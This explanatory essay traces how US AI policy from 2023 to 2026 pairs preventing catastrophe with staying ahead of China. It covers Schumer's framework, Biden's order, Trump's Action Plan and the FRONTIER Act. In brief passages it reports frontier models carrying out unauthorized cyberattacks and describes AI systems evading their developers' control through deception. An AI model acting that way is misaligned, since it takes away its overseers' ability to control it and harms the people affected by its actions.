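# The race with China in American AI regulation: preventing catastrophe while staying ahead

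## Background: a 2023 promise to prevent catastrophe and stay ahead of China

On 13 April 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then majority leader of the United States Senate, announced that he was working on a law to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The law would "prevent potentially catastrophic damage to our country" and make sure that the United States "advances and leads" in the technology. His press release, Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, stated both aims in one sentence. Schumer wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

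American politicians have kept pairing the two aims since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus in the House of Representatives whose members, like Schumer, hope to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. People still disagree about whether one set of rules can serve both aims, and which aim should yield if it can't.

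### What Schumer proposed

Schumer's word "simultaneously" implies that safety and leadership don't trade off against each other, or at least not much, but he gave no argument for this. His framework had four "guardrails", which he called Who, Where, How and Protect. Axios' *Schumer lays groundwork for Congress to regulate AI* (2023) had described them, citing a source who knew the proposal. A company would have to identify who trained an algorithm and for what audience (Who), disclose the source of its data (Where), explain how the system arrives at its responses (How), and set clear ethical boundaries (Protect). Schumer's office described the last guardrail as aligning AI with American values. Companies would also have to let independent experts review and test a system before its release or update, and show users the results.

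This list is slightly odd given the promise to prevent catastrophe. Three of the four guardrails are disclosure rules, and a label naming the training data would not stop a disaster. The harms the press release mentions are misuse, misinformation and bias. Only the testing requirement looks like it could catch a dangerous system in time, and Schumer named nobody with the power to hold back a system that failed it.

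The lawyers at Arnold & Porter noticed how little of the structure was up. In Arnold & Porter's *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023) they called the framework "bare scaffolding", and they could not tell whether the tests would cover all AI or only the riskier uses. Schumer had not yet drafted a bill, as Insurance Journal reported, and his spokesperson allowed that the work might run on into later Congresses. His staff compared the effort to the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Akin Gump's *New AI Legislative Framework Announced* (2023). That 2022 law subsidizes American chipmaking, so the precedent they reached for came from industrial competition and not from safety regulation. (They may only have meant the method, with many committees feeding one large bill.)

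Schumer never said what "catastrophic" damage would look like. In AI policy, catastrophic risk has come to mean the chance that AI causes harm on a national or global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An example would be an AI system that escaped its operators and shut down a country's power grid. The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before Schumer's announcement, was a frontier model in April 2023 but no longer is, because more capable models have since been released.

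In 2023, talk of losing control of AI was largely conjecture. By December 2026, some of it had happened on a small scale when frontier models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recounts. The article also repeats an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a one in four chance of AI's future going very badly. Nobody can check that estimate, and Amodei sells the technology he is judging, but it shows how common the word "catastrophic" has become in ordinary political speech.

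### Why China was in it

On 11 April 2023, two days before Schumer's announcement, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. Schumer called the draft a "wake-up call" and said that the United States must not let China lead on innovation or write the rules. These are separate risks, because even if a country built the best models, other governments could still copy its rival's law.

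DigiChina's translation of China's draft rules, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), runs to 21 articles. A company would have to submit a security assessment to the regulator before offering a service to the public. It would be responsible for the legality of its training data, and would have to describe that data to the authorities when asked and require users to give their real identities. The system's output would have to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and could not contain anything that subverted state power. If the system produced forbidden content, the company would have three months to retrain the model to prevent it from happening again. The fines would be small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000 then), though the authorities could also suspend the service.

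Much of this resembles Schumer's framework. Both included a check before release and required companies to say where their data came from. Article 10 of the Chinese draft also required companies to state their intended users, which is close to the "Who" in Schumer's framework. But Chinese companies would report to the state, under an existing procedure for online services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people, while Schumer wanted outside experts to do the testing and users to see the results. This difference gives some substance to his remark about the rules of the road, because very similar requirements can serve censorship or inform customers, depending on who writes the law.

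That week, the race with China was a reason to regulate, because Washington was behind if Beijing was writing rules and it was not. Axios reported that the people drafting the framework had the same two worries, China's progress with the technology and its influence on the rules.

That was an unusual use of the argument. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance, collected earlier cases of businesspeople citing China as a reason not to regulate. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress at a hearing on privacy law that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. A trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple made a similar case in 2021 against antitrust bills in the House. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wanted to wait until something bad happened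 before regulating AI, arguing that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

Schmidt's factual claim was already doubtful before the April draft, because a 2022 Chinese regulation required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, as the newsletter also pointed out. But his argument never depended entirely on that claim, and it persisted after the claim no longer held. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

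China beat the United States in the narrower race to write AI rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on administrative measures for generative artificial intelligence services*, the Chinese regulator adopted its measures on 10 July 2023 and they took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft. In December 2026, Associated Press reported that lawmakers in Washington still had no clear consensus on the core ideas of a federal AI law.

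### The race before 2023

The race framing is the habit of describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. In a typical example, members of both parties backed keeping America's lead at a congressional hearing in June 2026, which Quaggin (2026) reported under the headline *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

China's government paired AI leadership with safety almost six years before Schumer did so in a press release. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI, which is translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to draw level with the advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading standard in some technologies by 2025, and become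 the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It listed high-end chips and core algorithms among the things China lacked. It also wrote that AI must stay safe, reliable and controllable, and wanted a first set of AI laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025.

American officials paid more attention to the 2030 target. On 1 March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created through a defense act, published a 756-page report. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) highlighted its warning that China could soon replace the United States as the world's AI leader. In their covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt, who chaired the commission, and his vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that America was "not prepared to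 defend or compete in the AI era" and had to win. They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, since most of the world's cutting-edge chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China. They did leave room for cooperation, for instance on vaccines, where they wanted the United States to race "together with partners".

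The commissioners had named data, talent and computing power as the three things AI developers compete for. Governments can restrict computing power, or compute, more easily than the other two because training and running AI models takes physical chips that somebody has to make and ship. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to send China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and Chinese-owned factories above a certain technical level could expect a refusal (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Officials justified the controls by citing weapons and surveillance, and one also cited China's 2030 goal.

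Chip restrictions do not fully restrict compute, though, because a Chinese developer can rent time on American-designed chips in a data center in a third country. The Commerce Department addressed this gap only in November 2026, Lau and colleagues report.

All of this policy is meant to protect the lead, which is how far American AI is ahead of Chinese AI, usually given in months. If a Chinese model matches in September a score that an American model reached in March, the lead is six months *on that test*. Counting chips, engineers, or factories that use AI could give a different answer, and a country can be ahead by one measure and behind by another. Navigating AI Risks argued similarly in 2023 that a country may lead in research and still lose out if it has too few engineers to spread the results through its economy. Politicians often make claims about the lead without saying which measure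 they are using, which makes those claims almost meaningless.

### Four positions and the facts that divide them

The people who argue about Schumer's pairing fall roughly into four camps.

- The speed-first position is that regulation which slows American AI is itself the greater danger, because China would take the lead.
- The lead-and-regulate position, which is Schumer's own, is that the United States can and should stay ahead of China and also bind its AI developers to safety rules.
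- Race critics hold that the race framing is inaccurate, self-fulfilling, self-interested or a bad guide to policy.
- The joint-limits position is that the main danger is racing itself, so the United States should seek limits that bind China too.

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to keep an authoritarian government from dominating a technology, but much of it is about facts.

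Whether the United States can prevent catastrophe and stay ahead depends partly on the size of its lead, and on whether China is trying to win the contest that Americans describe. A long lead leaves time for rules, but a lead of a few weeks might not. Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that the lead was large enough to justify guardrails even if they stifled some innovation, but that conclusion has to be checked against the latest measurement of the lead. It also matters how much the rules slow development. If a safety test delays a model by a week, the worry about losing speed mostly goes away, but if it delays the model by a year, the two goals become hard to pursue "simultaneously," as Schumer proposed.

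People also disagree about whether racing makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by leading companies to cut their testing short. The case for joint limits depends heavily on the answer, as well as on whether China would accept limits and whether anyone could verify that it kept to them. It is also unclear whether the race argument has stopped any American law, because bills fail for many reasons and opponents who mention China may have had the votes to win anyway.

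### Events from 2023 to December 2026

- 21 June 2023: Schumer presents the SAFE Innovation Framework, a development of his April guardrails, as Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023) records.
- 17 October 2023: The Commerce Department tightens the chip controls with the rules in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).
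- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: The Trump administration agrees to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.
- June 2026: Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduces a bill on the safety of frontier models, one of several in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
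- September 2026: Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping agree to set up an AI safety channel, the subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord with Trump.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- 20 November 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces that Trump and Xi want humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
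- 1 December 2026: Senate Democrats re-elect Schumer as their leader.

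## How federal documents combine catastrophic risk and leadership

Schumer's April 2023 promise did not indicate which aim should yield. Federal AI policy documents since then have related safety and leadership in at least four ways. Sometimes they give each aim its own provisions without explaining how one affects the other. Sometimes they treat leadership as a limit on safety rules and reject any rule that slows American companies too much. Sometimes they treat leadership as a means to safety, because the country with the best models can test them first and has the most say over how others use them. And sometimes they treat defeat by China as the catastrophe itself, which leaves little to balance because anything that slows America down brings the catastrophe closer.

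A politician can sound very alarmed and oblige nobody to do anything, so it also matters whom each document binds, and to what.

### The SAFE Innovation speech and the Senate roadmap

In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, a speech of 21 June 2023, Schumer put innovation ahead of the four aims that SAFE stands for: Security, Accountability, Foundations (meaning democratic foundations) and Explainability. He said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that "Innovation must be our north star", and his summary of the framework began with "Innovation first" and listed the other four afterwards.

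Part of his case for safety rules was that they would help innovation. If people thought AI was unsafe, he argued, their distrust would "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". This argument treats safety as a means to leadership, so it justifies only as much safety as the public needs to feel reassured, which could be much less than is needed to prevent a disaster.

Schumer did warn of disasters in the speech. He spoke of the "risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether", and said that in the hands of autocracies or criminal groups the dangers "could be extreme". Under Foundations, he treated losing to China as the catastrophe, warning that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game for AI" and that democracy could then enter "an era of steep decline". Under Explainability, he cited foreign rivals as a reason to limit a rule. Forcing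 companies to reveal their algorithms would "empower our adversaries", he said, so users should get a simple explanation of an answer rather than the inner workings.

Schumer also made an argument about racing that had nothing to do with China. Companies might not add guardrails on their own, he said, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so". That is a good reason for a binding law. (It is also a reason to worry about countries, which have competitors that Congress can't force to do anything, but he didn't take it there.)

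In June 2023, Schumer announced a series of AI Insight Forums instead of proposing such a law. Senators would hear from developers, scientists, workers and advocates at these meetings, because he thought ordinary hearings were too slow. "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" was seventh on his list of ten topics. Schumer and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine forums between September and December 2023. They published the resulting roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024.

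The roadmap called on Congress to raise spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year, a level taken from Schmidt's commission. It was much less specific about preventing catastrophe. It encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards. Schumer had proposed compulsory testing outright in April 2023, but the roadmap asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

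### Biden's order and memorandum

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the forums were still meeting. The order opened with AI's "promise and peril", and the first of its eight principles was that AI must be "safe and secure". The second was that responsible innovation and competition would allow the United States to lead in AI.

Biden's order was fairly exact about what it meant by catastrophe. It concerned models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require developers of such models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which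 testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Until the Commerce Department chose another threshold, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

For safety, the order required developers to report test results, but it gave no official the power to stop a release.

Biden also eased some of the tension between preventing catastrophe and staying ahead by broadening the definition of leadership. American leadership was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", he wrote, because it also meant pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad, with other countries "including our competitors". If inventing safeguards counts as leading, safety rules can't make a country lose its lead. This is partly a trick of definition, since a country with excellent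 safeguards and second-rate models would still be behind in the sense that worries most people who talk about China. Biden did not rely on it entirely, and also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had bound developers for less than fifteen months.

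In the national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden reversed the emphasis by putting leadership first, both in the title and among the three objectives. He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed", and that ceding the technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". This argument for leadership as a means to safety assumes that whoever leads shapes how the world uses AI, and that the United States would use its position to make AI safer than China would. The first assumption is plausible, but the second depends on what the United States does with its lead, and the memorandum's provisions on this were concrete but modest. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before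 their release. Developers could decline, because the duties fell on federal agencies.

### Trump's Action Plan and the White House Accord

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country that builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It brings up safety rules early, mostly as a hazard, because American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the lead. The plan thus limits safety rules to those that don't threaten that lead. Since Trump's introduction calls unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative, the plan comes close to treating defeat as a catastrophe too.

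America's AI Action Plan addresses catastrophic risk as well as competition with China. Near the end, after passages on countering Chinese influence and enforcing chip controls, it acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks", naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that the government work with AI companies to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. It also recommends research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, on the grounds that even their developers understand them poorly.

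The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the evaluations. It is Biden's AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center still tests models, a continuity with Biden that is easy to miss if you read only the plan's opening pages. The plan also calls for the government to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

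Still, these were recommendations to agencies, and developers could refuse to take part in the evaluations. The plan included catastrophic dangers but did not require anyone to address them. Its critics have a stronger case when they object to the missing duties than when they say the plan left out catastrophe.

In early June 2026 the White House asked more of developers, issuing an executive order that requested early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not show whether the signatories expect machines far more capable than humans. The signatories mainly agreed that internal and external auditors should assess safety, and they left open the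 possibility of later regulation, the Associated Press reported.

None of the accord's commitments are enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and encouraged "self-policing". The reported commitments don't mention the race with China, but it probably explains why they are voluntary, given Trump's reluctance to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead.

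### The FRONTIER Act

The sharpest account of catastrophe is in a bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also had a lot about leadership, including a provision that would have had federal agencies build coalitions of like-minded governments, expressly excluding China, to promote American AI standards. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws.

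*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the drafters split up their draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. This put the two aims in different bills, and the safety bill moved more slowly. The bills on research and technology programs cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in September. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House received that bill on 23 July, not in June as Crowell & Moring reported.

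Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of a few things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people couldn't get from public sources;
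- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property, and the lawful activities of the federal government don't count at all.

The threshold for a frontier model is again 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who deploys a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and tell the government within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control. A developer that had taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing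 catastrophic risk and pay for an outside audit every year. At least every six months, a government-licensed verifier would assess developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, including the models they use only internally.

Breaking the transparency and reporting rules could cost $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a single duty for a year could owe $365 million. According to Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or use in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither Schumer's 2023 proposal nor Biden's order gave anyone that power.

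The bill's definitions and its transparency and reporting rules mention neither China nor American leadership. Leadership does appear in a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, who promised that the law would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". The statement repeats the April 2023 pairing almost unchanged, again with no argument connecting the two goals, but this time there are penalties attached to the rules on catastrophic risk.

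Licensed verifiers could still end up considering American leadership when they assess catastrophic risk. They would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The definition doesn't limit what counts as a benefit, so a developer could presumably argue that keeping America ahead of China is one. A verifier who agreed would have to weigh that benefit against the chance of mass death, though the regulations might rule this out.

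The bill's wording is also relevant to the complaint that safety rules would restrict only American companies. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, with no exception for foreign companies. A Chinese developer with American customers would probably be covered, though the Attorney General might have trouble collecting the fine.

Trahan's revised version would move the bill towards safety in three ways. In an outline published on 19 November 2026, which Targeted News Service carried in part, she calls for more incident reporting and for disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her version would also keep stronger state laws in place, and that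 she had yet to release the full text at the end of November. Obernolte has not signed on, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

### The documents side by side

Only two of these documents put duties on AI developers, and both do so for safety, since nobody can order a company to stay ahead of China. Governments pursue leadership by spending money, restricting what China can buy, or leaving companies alone. The goal of leadership therefore tends to affect AI law when officials decide not to write a rule.

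| Document | On catastrophe | On China or leadership | Which aim comes first | Binding duty | Relation between the aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Innovation speech, June 2023 | Dangers "could be extreme" | Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us" | Innovation | None | Leadership as the limit; defeat as the catastrophe |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Committees to study compulsory testing | $32 billion a year for research | Innovation | None | Side by side |
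| Biden's order, October 2023 | "Promise and peril"; weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Leadership includes safeguards | Safety | Developers had to report training and test results, until January 2025 | Safeguards as part of leadership |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Voluntary tests of frontier models | "Losing ground to strategic competitors" | Leadership | On federal agencies only | Leadership as the means to safety |
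| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Novel national security risks" | "A race to achieve global dominance" | Leadership | None on developers | Leadership as the limit; defeat close to being the catastrophe |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Auditors to assess safety | No reported commitment | Safety, in the reported terms | None; voluntary | Leadership as the limit, judging by Trump's other remarks |
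| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In the sponsors' statements | Safety | On developers, if Congress passes it | Side by side |

### "AI nationalism" in the Senate hearings

Senators also heard public testimony while they worked on the roadmap. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then did a thematic analysis, grouping passages of testimony by recurring idea. She found three shared understandings of AI: that it has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and what she calls "AI nationalism".

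Leach uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. William Dally of Nvidia told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was making AI reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned against adopting "the Chinese model approach" to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Leach concludes that such talk shuts out criticism by making restraint look un-American.

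Schmidt wanted light rules because China wasn't stopping for regulation, while Gupta wanted them because China regulates so heavily. These can't both be the reason, and since opposite claims about China are used to support the same conclusion, the argument for light rules doesn't always seem to depend much on China.

The study shows what these arguments look like better than it shows how common they were. Leach doesn't count the statements under each theme and mentions no second reader who checked her grouping, and she set out to find framings that serve the industry. Her claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented technology companies is also weakly supported. She writes at one point that ten of sixteen witnesses came from industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom 11 have a current industry label, and three of those 11 are also listed as academics or ethics researchers.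 Some of her quotations support weaker claims than the ones she makes. Gupta also said that "something needs to be done", and nothing in Coons's remark opposes regulation.

The hearings also covered catastrophic risk, despite their nationalism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the senators he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". At the first hearing, he proposed that the government license the most powerful models. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body. These proposals count against Leach's objection that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed development or limited the companies' power.

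## The case for speed: regulation would hand the lead to China

People who hold the speed-first position usually state only a piece of it at a time, in a speech or a social media post. Put together, their remarks make an argument with five premises:

1. AI will decide which countries have the most economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Regulation slows American developers.
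4. China will not slow down in return.
5. A world led by Chinese AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

They conclude that the United States should regulate its AI developers as lightly as possible, or not at all.

The first four premises are factual, although the claim about power is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The last is mostly a value judgment, because it compares two bad outcomes, an authoritarian government dominating the world and a catastrophe caused by AI. It also has a factual part, since people who agree on how bad each outcome would be can still disagree about how likely each one is.

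### Why a small lead could matter

Trump sums up the claim about power as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Many of his opponents agree. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Schumer's warning that a country beaten by China in AI would "fall behind everywhere: economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Schumer still wants safety rules, so people can believe that AI is decisive without accepting the case for speed.

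Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think that even a few months matter. If each AI system built a better successor, a small head start might grow until nobody could close the gap. Arbel and Tokson reject the race framing but concede that this could produce a lasting lead. They doubt it would, because technological development usually brings diminishing returns and developers would still need more hardware and electricity. If they're right, the lead is worth having, but losing a month of it wouldn't decide the race.

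The writer Sebastian Mallaby thinks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If so, delaying the best American model by a few weeks would matter much less than scaring businesses away from using AI.

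David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump said in November that China was a year behind. The argument for speed is strongest when the lead is about this size, because the United States could easily keep a five-year lead under some rules, and would have no lead to protect if China were level.

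### Whether rules would slow only America

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Representative Brian Babin, another Texas Republican, similarly argued in a July 2026 op-ed, *Trump sees the China threat*, that American leadership isn't guaranteed and that the race depends on smart policy rather than government control.

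A rule could slow a developer down by taking engineers away from building models to write compliance reports, by delaying releases for compulsory tests, or by being so unclear that the company waits for its lawyers to work out what it requires. But Cruz's comparison with Europe is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Europe already had fewer leading AI companies than the United States before it passed its AI Act, so the law can't explain the whole difference.

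Vice President JD Vance worries about what the People's Republic of China (P.R.C.) would do if America paused AI development to work on safety. He said we could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Trump goes further and says that "China has no guardrails".

China does regulate AI. Its regulator adopted rules for generative AI in 2023, and The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) dates the country's first major AI regulations to 2021. But Vance's worry requires only that Beijing wouldn't hold back its strongest models just because Washington had, and a rule that chatbots must reflect "Socialist Core Values" doesn't necessarily make anyone train a weaker model.

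A more serious objection is that if America slowed down, China might have to slow down too. Chinese developers rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, which ties their progress to America's. The Conversation borrows an analogy from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which America is a speedboat and China is the water skier behind it, who slows when the boat does.

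A defender of speed can answer that America might lose its lead by slowing down, even if China slowed too, because Chinese developers could keep copying the last American models until they caught up. It's less clear how quickly they could advance after that, as Sheehan estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, two months after Schumer's announcement. He argued that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control a population and intends to spread that use abroad, so the West should develop and adopt AI as fast as it can. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

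Officials have since made the same comparison. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Two days later, Republican Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race", and Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

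The worry behind the comic-book language is sensible. A government that requires AI to follow the party line at home might well build the same limits into the systems it exports, and people in other countries could come to depend on those systems. But Banks and Mast were speaking at an event about export controls, which are meant to slow China down. Their view of China supports restricting its chip supply at least as well as it supports leaving American developers unregulated.

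Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to put AI into a variety of military systems, so he was talking about how quickly to adopt AI, not how to regulate the companies that make it.

Hegseth's claim is plausible for some military uses, since an army that decides too slowly can lose a war. However, "imperfect alignment" could describe either a planning tool that sometimes misreads an order or a system that escapes its operators' control, and Hegseth does not distinguish between them in his comparison. Accepting the first kind of failure for the sake of speed might be reasonable, but accepting the second would require a much stronger argument.

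### Trump's position from September to November 2026

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated industry slowdown. This was awkward for advocates of speed, who want to protect these developers from delay. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, reported that Trump and Sacks still defended minimal regulation that weekend.

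Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen". According to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he acknowledged a need for some regulation without saying what kind, and argued that winning would help address the risks.

He was more combative the next day. In a post reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also criticized Amodei. According to RedState, the administration had used some of that power against Amodei's company, Anthropic, in June, when it blocked foreign access to the company's most advanced models on national security grounds. Anthropic then cut off all its customers.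 So Trump was willing to disrupt a leading American developer when he thought security required it, even at the risk of slowing American AI development.

The same month, he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by phone in front of a conference audience that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

Trump took this position to the United Nations on 22 September. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China had signed. Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared the warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismissed. "We're going to encourage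 it, not rein it in," he said, quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

The race argument doesn't really support this speech. Rules that bind only Americans might help China, but an international agreement that China also obeyed would slow both countries. There are other objections to such an agreement, such as that China might cheat, but Trump's remarks about climate change suggest he mostly didn't believe there was a danger to control.

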